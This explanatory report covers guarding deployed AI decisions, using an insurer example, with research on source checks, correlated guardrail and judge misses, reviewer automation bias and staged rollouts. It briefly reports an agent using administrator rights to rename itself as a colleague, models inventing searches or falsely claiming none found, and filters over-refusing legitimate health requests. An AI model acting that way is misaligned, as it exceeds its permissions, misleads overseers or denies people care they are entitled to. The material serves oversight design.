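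None of these filters would catch many of the insurer's 400 errors, which contain nothing dangerous or offensive. To catch close to 90% of them, the insurer would need checks that compare the answer with the patient's file and the policy.

### Checks against source documents

A simple source check pulls the dates, amounts and clause numbers out of an answer and searches for them in the documents. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a version that accepts exact and near matches, tests whether related figures add up, and combines the results into a score. The system withholds any answer that scores below a threshold, which the researchers set on 15,090 responses and then applied unchanged to 2,700 others.

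When a model runs searches, software can also record each one and compare the record with what the model later reports. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) found that this caught 94.2% of invented searches and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. At the insurer, such a false report could lead to refusing a patient for lack of physiotherapy records that the search had returned. The method caught only 78.4% of invented outside sources, because checking those requires fetching web pages that may have changed or become unavailable.

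Automatic checks have particular trouble with numbers. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic check with human labels on 50 samples. The check caught 98.9% of obvious fabrications but missed 46.6% of errors in the size of a figure. It also wrongly flagged 13% of sound outputs, mostly because a model had given a correct amount in a different format. An insurer's check could likewise flag a correct dose because one document gives it in milligrams and another in grams.

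More flexible checks use a language model to judge whether the source supports an answer. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A purpose-built detector caught almost all fabrications, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct. It treated incomplete answers and refusals as fabrications, so the researchers used a second model to sort the flags.

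*Mycelium* (2026) argues that a score for such a detector depends on both the detector and the benchmark, since benchmarks differ in what they count as an error. The insurer therefore has to measure catch and false-alarm rates on its own files. A source check also won't detect when the model misreads a clause but quotes it perfectly. Every quotation will match, and all 200 patients affected by that clause could still receive a refusal.

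### Adding a second check

The insurer's first check lets 40 errors through. Suppose it adds a second check that also misses 10% of errors. If the two checks' misses are independent, the second catches 36 of those 40 and four get through. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, all 40 get through and the second check adds only false alarms.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a formula for cases in between. Suppose a share g of errors defeats every check at once, perhaps because the scans are illegible, and the checks miss the remaining errors independently at rates m₁ and m₂. Then:

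share of errors that pass = g + (1 − g)m₁m₂

With g at 2% and both miss rates at 10%, about 3% of the insurer's errors pass, or 12 a month. A third check with the same miss rate would reduce this to just over eight. Adding more checks could not bring it below eight, because eight errors a month defeat every check. The insurer would gain more by asking doctors to resend illegible scans.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks missed the same errors, using 560 agent actions that a guardrail should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 pattern-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But when two judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the rate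 expected if their misses were independent. If the insurer's two checks overlapped as much as those two judges, about 20 errors a month would get past both instead of four.

Using a second judge from another company helped little in Yang's test. Models in larger panels also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

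Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with one another more often when they were wrong, as did models from the same company. An insurer that uses one company's model both to decide and to check therefore takes a known risk that the check will miss the model's errors.

Rules and judges work differently, which probably explains why their misses overlapped so little, although Yang's sample was too small to establish that the misses were independent. Rules also fail badly outside the area they were written for, and they missed 52.9% of a separate set of actions, mostly in cloud computing. Adding a package of cloud rules reduced the rules' misses but didn't help the combined system, because the judges were already catching those actions. The insurer should evaluate a new check by the errors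 it catches that existing checks miss, rather than by its accuracy alone.

SAGE is a proposed complete set of controls, including release approvals, several detectors, output checks and rollback. Eslamimehr's July 2026 study doesn't show how well SAGE would work, because the live controls were specified but not deployed. In the study's experiment, ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models each received 84 prompts without SAGE guardrails. Other models then judged the answers, but only 449 of 1,588 attempted judgments succeeded.

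The eight models with enough judgments had average harmful-compliance scores between 0 and 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the judged answers refused a harmless request. No person checked the judgments. The models answered each prompt once and had no tools or conversation history, so the low scores provide little evidence about agents or rare failures. Eslamimehr acknowledges these limits and warns against treating the scores as an upper bound on the harm the models could do in use.

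### How much human review a target requires

An escalation rule needs a sign that something may be wrong, such as missing evidence or low model confidence. Missing evidence is more dependable because software can check whether a file contains physiotherapy records without relying on the model. Low confidence is harder to use because it depends on the model's estimate of whether it is right.

In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, mostly at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested how well that estimate works. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. Answers with confidence above a chosen threshold went through automatically, and the rest counted as going to a clinician.

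The researchers used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They calculated reliability like this:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

To qualify, a system needed an accuracy of at least 76% at the lower end of its margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

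How finely a system grades its confidence also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of sending every case to a clinician met the target. Sonnet 5's threshold overshot the target, reaching an estimated 86%, so the exact gap between two systems at one target is only a rough measure of their difference. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because the lower end of its range was 72.5%.

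No clinician reviewed the escalated cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, so no arrangement could exceed 90% reliability. To reach just 85%, every system had to send more than nine in ten cases to review. The researchers also calculated that reviewers would have to be right 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4.

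The insurer can do the same calculation. It tolerates 300 errors a month, and its check fails to flag 40. The reviewers can therefore make at most 260 errors on the 840 flagged cases, an accuracy of at least 69%. The insurer can test whether they meet that level before release by giving them flagged files whose correct answers it already knows.

Vendors can also make a guardrail look better by counting every action it flags for human review as a success. One of Yang's judges flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those 47 count as successes, but 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is fair only if a person reviews the flagged actions and makes the right decision.

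Contradictory evidence should also trigger escalation, because agents often ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine the full records of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. If a claims file contains both a bill for six weeks of physiotherapy and a note that the physiotherapy never took place, a rule should send the file to a person instead of leaving the model to choose between them.

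### Legitimate requests that get blocked

A false alarm may delay a patient's treatment by an hour or deny it altogether, depending on what the software does next. Assuming errors are equally likely among refusals and approvals, 384 of the insurer's 480 false alarms fall on correct approvals. If reviewers clear them the same day, they do little harm. If the software automatically turns a flagged approval into a refusal, 384 patients lose treatment they are entitled to, nearly five times as many as the 80 whom the model would have wrongly refused. A flag can also warn a professional without blocking anything, as an alert system in Kenyan clinics does.

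Medical researchers have rarely studied this kind of harm. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5 Deployment* points out that audits of medical models mostly look for answers that are too permissive. It cites a comparison on 250 neurosurgery exam questions with images, in which one model declined 102 and another attempted them all. The paper itself examines filters that Anthropic introduced in June 2026, which send requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to an older model. A fallback answer is better than none, but a deployer that has tested only the first model doesn't know how accurate the fallback is.

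Guardrails can also raise more false alarms for some groups and topics than for others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that lists of banned words suppressed harmless material from sex educators and LGBTQ people, as well as ordinary mentions of body parts. Such a filter at the insurer could delay requests for gynaecological or HIV care. The insurer should therefore compare false-alarm rates across treatments, languages and patient groups, as it does with the model's errors.

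A block can even create a new error. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating model. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The sample included only failures, so it doesn't show how often filters cause such errors. But the insurer should check what its own software does when the model returns nothing. The software should escalate the case by default, because recording a refusal would be dangerous.

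### Why permission limits work differently

Unlike a content filter, a permission limit doesn't have to detect an error to contain it. If the insurer's model cannot send refusal letters, a wrong refusal remains a recommendation, however convincing it looks.

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which governs what it can infer, which tools it can use and what it can do. Both can prevent harm that an output filter would miss. For example, an agent might read a patient's identity records unnecessarily but leave them out of its answer, so the filter would have nothing to detect.

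*Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested gates on 5,188 attempts by a medical agent to open protected patient data. The gates decided whether to allow each attempt before the agent received any data. Some relied on a written rule and the agent's stated reasoning. A gate that has to interpret reasoning can wrongly refuse access that the task requires. Permission limits are most dependable when they don't require such judgement, for example when the agent's account has no access to identity records.

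Wang and colleagues describe a failure made possible by excess permissions. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. A filter for dangerous content would not have flagged the message, but an account without administrator rights couldn't have made the name change.

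Eslamimehr states the difference mathematically. The miss rates of content filters have to be measured and can change. But if the software contains no route from the model to a forbidden action, the probability that the model takes that action is zero, whatever its filters miss. The insurer therefore has to test for forgotten accounts and badly configured permissions that could open such a route.

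Permission limits can't stop a model from choosing wrongly among the actions they allow. An insurer's model that may only approve requests can still approve an unnecessary operation. But limits on the number and cost of approvals can cap the insurer's losses. If the model may approve at most 100 requests a day, each costing no more than $500, wrongful approvals can cost the insurer at most $50,000 a day, even if the model misreads every file and every filter fails. Content filters can reduce losses below that cap, but an unfamiliar kind of error could suddenly make them almost useless.

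## Experiments on people who review a model's output

When a rule escalates a file, the patient depends on the reviewer to tell whether the model is wrong. The residual-error formula uses the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches and the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. Experiments on doctors, recruiters and benefits caseworkers give rough estimates of both, and many found catch rates well below the 60% used in the insurer's calculations.

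### Doctors shown planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. They meant the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

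Graders who didn't know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average covers all six cases. If the errors planted in three of them did not affect scores on the other three, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the bad advice.

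The loss may be the ordinary effect of wrong information, whether it comes from a model or a person. A confident colleague who gave the same bad advice might have done similar damage, but the trial can't show whether this is so because no group received the same errors from a person. The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice.

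The choice of remedy depends on why a model's errors mislead doctors. If doctors trust machines too much, reminding them that the model makes mistakes should help. If any plausible falsehood would mislead them, whatever its source, they need independent information to check the model's output against.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, because the cases were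 hard. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could come from the advice, and in such a small study it could also have arisen by chance.

The raw rate of agreement with a wrong model therefore overstates automation bias. It is still the right number for the insurer, because a patient loses treatment whether the reviewer copied the model's mistake or made the same mistake independently.

Reviewers can accept wrong answers even when the questions are easy. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India on straightforward questions, such as when a vaccination is due. The workers followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart only to some extent.

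At those rates, reviewers at the insurer would introduce far more errors than they corrected. Even if every reviewer who rejected a wrong answer then gave the right one, 235 of the model's 400 errors would remain, and reviewers would replace about 1,470 correct answers with wrong ones. With these reviewers, checking every request reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than 27% of the time. Trained claims reviewers who know that the model is usually right would probably overturn far fewer correct answers, but the insurer has to measure how many they overturn.

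*The Decision to Verify* (2026) shows why it is hard to improve reviewers' performance on correct and incorrect answers at the same time. Members of the public who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was correct and worse when it was wrong. People who said they were familiar with a topic also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, so reviewers' confidence in their own knowledge is a poor basis for choosing them.

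In an earlier mammography experiment (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

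Experience helped, but the very experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such findings as signals that need confirmation because they rest on single studies or limited designs. The mammography system also gave only a category, whereas a language model can add a persuasive argument, which might mislead a radiologist further or reveal the mistake.

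### Doctors with access to a stronger model

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their normal reference sources. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

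The doctors apparently left much of the model's help unused. But the researchers had refined the prompt for the model-only runs, while the doctors wrote their own, and nine of the 25 doctors given GPT-4 had used it at most once before. The scoring also rewarded a full written account of the evidence, which a language model produces easily. The trial measured how much doctors gained from access to the model, so it doesn't show how often they caught its errors.

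Later trials found more benefit. Goh's group tested 92 doctors on decisions about managing patients, and *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors who had training on AI.

| Trial | Task | Model | Gain over doctors without the model (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | Diagnosing written cases | GPT-4 | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
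| Goh's later trial, 92 doctors | Managing patients in written cases | GPT-4 | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Trial of 60 AI-trained doctors | Diagnosing written cases | GPT-4o | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, 13 doctors | Listing up to three diagnoses after a spoken consultation | Assistant built on GPT-4o | 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |

The largest gain came in a trial where doctors without the model averaged about 43%, so they had far more room to improve than the Americans. In the Spanish study, the comparison group couldn't use any reference works, and the paper lists the company that makes the assistant among the authors' affiliations.

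Training may explain part of the difference, but the doctors who scored 14 points lower when the output contained planted errors had also completed AI training. Training may help people make better use of good answers without making them much better at recognising bad ones.

### When a pair beats its better half

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% CI 0.07 to 0.39) than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination usually did better than people alone but often did worse than the AI alone.

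*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises how results varied around the average. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair tended to outperform either alone, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. Pairing led to losses on decision tasks and gains on content creation.

A plausible explanation is that people who are better at the task also know better when to overrule the model. At the insurer, unaided reviewers get 6% of requests wrong and the model gets 4% wrong, so if this pattern holds there, having reviewers check all of the model's output would add errors. Review might still help with particular requests, such as those for rare operations, where the clinicians know more than the model.

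Most of the systems in the meta-analysis weren't large language models, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. The newer medical trials don't overturn the pattern, because they mostly show that doctors do better with a model than without one, which isn't the comparison an organisation faces when it considers sole decision authority.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which requires no skill at judging its arguments. That strategy becomes less useful as models can correctly answer more of the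 questions their reviewers can.

### Hiring, lending, benefits and law

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates for interview, with four minutes for each choice. The main candidates had work histories of similar quality, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, giving some of them biases modelled on real systems and others extreme biases.

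Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI's recommendations favoured one group, people followed them up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes influenced even people who thought poorly of them.

The candidates were similar, so each choice was defensible and the bias appeared only in the totals. An insurance reviewer could likewise find an adequate reason to uphold every refusal while patients from one group kept being refused. Reviewing individual files therefore can't replace comparing error rates between groups.

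In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues got a different response from professionals. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose one job or loan applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some staff had no AI, some had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The systems used random forests, a conventional machine-learning method, so the experiment isn't evidence about generative AI.

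The professionals followed both systems' advice about equally, but not very closely. When the advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the advice. The generic system still shifted their choices against women and Italians, while the fair one reduced gender bias but left nationality bias in place.

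People followed AI more closely in one experiment than in the other, but in both, human reviewers let its bias through. The difference may be partly because the professionals could see applicants' age, education, income and interview scores, and had views on which mattered. When they did not follow the AI, it was partly to favour the applicants they already preferred.

Results are more encouraging in benefits work. Nava, which developed a chatbot to explain programme rules, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions. Those without the chatbot's suggestions got 49% right. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. If that is a relative increase, caseworkers with the suggestions got about 69% right.

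The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, so the average gain depends partly on the mix they chose. The low starting accuracy also matters. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of refusals of food stamps, the main US food benefit, are incorrect. Advice can help people who are wrong half the time much more than it can help claims reviewers who are right 94% of the time.

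### Deciding before seeing the answer

Reviewers who must record a decision before seeing the model's can't simply adopt the model's decision. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, a GPT-based system showed its assessment either before or after the clinician made theirs, then summarised where the two agreed and differed. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary references. Deciding first brought no clear gain in accuracy, but it should matter most when the model is wrong, and an average over mostly sound advice would hide that effect.

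Suppose the insurer's reviewers decide the 2,000 proposed refusals without seeing the model's answers, and a senior clinician settles every disagreement. If the reviewers also refuse 6% of the 80 files that the model was wrong to refuse, which is their general error rate, about five wrongful refusals stand. If they repeat the model's mistake as often as the unassisted Spanish doctors did, 31 stand. The true figure depends on whether the same files are difficult for both the model and the reviewers.

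Blind decisions add little reading time, because a proper review requires reading the whole file anyway. They also leave a record of independent judgement, which would help the insurer meet legal tests of meaningful review. The queue has to include some proposed approvals, or reviewers could infer the model's answer from receiving a file.

### Explanations and arguments

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether an explanation helps by giving 101 American radiologists 20 short cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in one of three formats.

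| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists working alone (95% CI) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the answer, and GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every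 format or wrong in every format. However, that second analysis left out the cases where the format made the most difference.

More surprisingly, the group given the list of five diagnoses followed the model's wrong first choice most often, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. A list can look thorough without giving the reader any new way to check it.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online to answer difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This raised accuracy on questions where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The design therefore suits decisions where a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction. The insurer could have the model write the best case for approving each request it proposes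 to refuse.

In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, and some were given a search plan from GPT-4. Participants with and without the plan became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Telling reviewers to "check the output" may have the same effect if they search for support and stop when they find some.

Reviewers check output better when they know where to look. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a model more as its output gets harder to verify. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes software for lawyers that points out unsupported claims and omissions in summaries of witness testimony. Omissions deserve particular attention because someone who reads only the summary can't notice what it left out. An insurance reviewer, for example, would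 benefit more from a link to the missing physiotherapy record than from another paragraph defending the refusal.

### Warnings

The best direct evidence for warnings comes from a second trial with planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were flawed. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a red, amber or green light, both based on ratings by three models from different families.

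Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be little more than a point. This gain can't be used to estimate how much of the loss in the first trial warnings would undo, because the model and the doctors were different. That loss was about twice as large. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

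This kind of warning is only as reliable as the models that produce it. Three other models may easily recognise errors that researchers plant in one model's advice. But when all the models share a mistake, as they often did in the tests of combined judges, the light would be green on the files where the reviewer most needs a warning.

General warnings look weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as often as the fair one. Reminding people of their own biases did somewhat better in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates were 13% more likely to pick people who didn't fit racial stereotypes. This was measured straight after the test, so the effect may fade long before the next annual training.

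### Second readers and caseloads

A second reviewer, like a second automatic check, helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrongful refusals leaves 32 of the insurer's 80 in place. A second reviewer with the same catch rate, who worked independently and could approve any request the first had refused, would cut that to 13. But the reviewers would wrongly approve 38 requests instead of 19, and reading time would nearly double. Much of the benefit could disappear if the second reviewer sees both the model's answer and the first reviewer's signature.

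A breast screening trial suggests a way to save reviewers' time. Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read every scan. In the MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, a non-generative AI system helped decide which scans needed two readers. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from allocating readers. The insurer could still try reserving second readers for refusals that are hard to reverse.

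The case for limiting caseloads is strong, although the experiments don't show how many files per hour are safe. Earlier research that Recchia and colleagues cite found that mental workload makes automation bias worse. The diagnostic trials also gave doctors a fair amount of time per case, with an average of 12.5 minutes in the first planted-error trial and a median of almost nine for those using GPT-4 in the American trial. An insurer that allows two minutes per file can't assume that its reviewers will do even as well as those doctors.

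### Planted errors in live work

Researchers plant errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch, and a deployer can do the same during normal work. The insurer might add 50 old files a month to the refusal queue, each with a wrong recommendation. Experts would already have agreed on the right answer for each file. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50 errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. If the rate is still 60% after six months and 300 files, the interval narrows to about 54% to 66%.

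As in validation, the planted errors should be errors the model really made. Some planted cases should contain correct refusals, to measure how often reviewers overturn them. The software also has to stop every planted decision before a letter or payment is generated.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains files with planted errors, but not which files they are. This may make them more careful, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the insurer keeps planting errors. If managers use the results mainly to punish individuals, reviewers can protect themselves by overturning anything doubtful. That would raise the catch rate, but they would also overturn more correct answers.

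### Months of routine work

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and errors were far more common than they should be in a system that has passed validation. In both of Qazi's trials, half of the cases contained an error. At the insurer, about one in every 25 proposed refusals would be wrongful. A reviewer who has just read 24 sound recommendations may check the next one less carefully than a doctor in a trial would. But a reviewer who works with the same model for months might learn which requests it gets wrong, especially if the insurer reports back on appeals. We can't tell which effect is stronger from an hour-long experiment with six cases.

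Participants in these studies also had no patients waiting, no manager asking about turnaround times and no responsibility for a real person's treatment. Pressure could make reviewers more likely to accept a model's output, though responsibility could make them check it more carefully. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives some reason to doubt that doctors copy AI text as readily in practice as in experiments. In that live trial, researchers couldn't distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't. But this doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught an error in the report.

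People may also stop using a tool. Use of the caseworkers' chatbot tended to decline during a later 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub. If half the staff stop opening a tool, the gain will be smaller than in an experiment where everyone saw its advice.

Reviewers who rely on a model may also lose the skill they need to check its output. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun routinely using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If claims reviewers lose skill in the same way, their catch rate will drop and the manual process will be a weaker fallback. The insurer could monitor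 this by giving each reviewer some files every month without the model's answer and comparing the reviewers' error rate on those files with the 6% they had before the model was introduced.

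## Field trials and staged releases

An organisation has to try a model and its reviewers on real cases to find out how they perform over months of work, and a staged release limits the harm the model can do in the meantime. The model starts with no influence on any case and gains authority in steps, each of which depends on the results of the previous one. Few trials have tested generative AI in live care, and the largest, in Kenya, tested a model that only advises. Utah's pilots are meant to go further and end with a model that prescribes on its own.

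### Four steps from test to full use

Suppose the insurer wants the model to approve requests on its own, while clinicians decide every refusal. The source check flags 672 of the 8,000 approvals for a reviewer. The other 7,328 would take effect without review, and 32 of those (0.4%) would be wrong. The insurer decides to tolerate errors in at most 1% of unreviewed approvals.

| Step | What happens to an unflagged approval | Result that allows the next step | Result that reverses the step |
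|---|---|---|---|
| Running without effect | Nobody acts on it, and reviewers decide as before | Experts find no more than 12 wrong approvals in 2,000 | None needed, since no patient is affected |
| Approval of every case | A reviewer reads it and releases it | Errors stay within the limit, and reviewers catch enough planted errors | Errors pass 1%, or reviewers can't keep up |
| Checking afterwards | It takes effect, and a reviewer reads it within two working days | Errors stay within the limit for another 2,000 approvals, and reviewers withdraw the wrong ones before treatment | Errors pass 1%, or a patient has a dangerous treatment before the check |
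| Sampling | It takes effect, and reviewers read a random 5% | This is the last step | The sample points to more than 1%, someone suffers serious harm, or the provider changes the model |

In a trial often called shadow mode, the model runs on the messy files that arrive that week, but its output doesn't affect any decisions. Reviewers get 6% of requests wrong, so their decisions are only a rough standard for judging the model. A senior clinician therefore has to settle disagreements between the model and the reviewer, and also read some of the files on which they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

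Requiring approval for every case tests the people and software around the model. Checking afterwards is safe only if the insurer can undo a mistake in time. An approved operation may be weeks away, which leaves time to withdraw the approval, but a patient may take the first tablet of an approved drug the same afternoon.

Moving forward a step should require stronger evidence than moving back. The insurer's system should make about nine errors, and the limit of 12 follows the same one-in-twenty rule as the pass mark in validation. A reasonable suspicion is enough to go back a step, because a false alarm takes up only reviewers' time. But reading all 7,328 approvals again would take about 1,830 hours a month, the work of 12 people.

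### Fewer errors at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors, provide most primary care in Kenya. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, GPT-4o reads the entries and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer still makes every decision, and can ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

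Penda released the tool in stages. The first version, in February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer asked for it. Penda's quality team read 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the advice could still have been unsafe. Officers used this version in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically.

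Testing the new version showed that advice came too late if it arrived when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, because the officer had often explained the plan already and found it awkward to change. An insurer couldn't discover this kind of problem while its model's output had no effect on decisions.

Penda then gave the tool to half of its clinicians, which limited the risk and created a comparison group. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated the clinical records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

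The benefit grew once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were improving their own practice. Clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert, since omitting information such as the patient's vital signs could trigger one.

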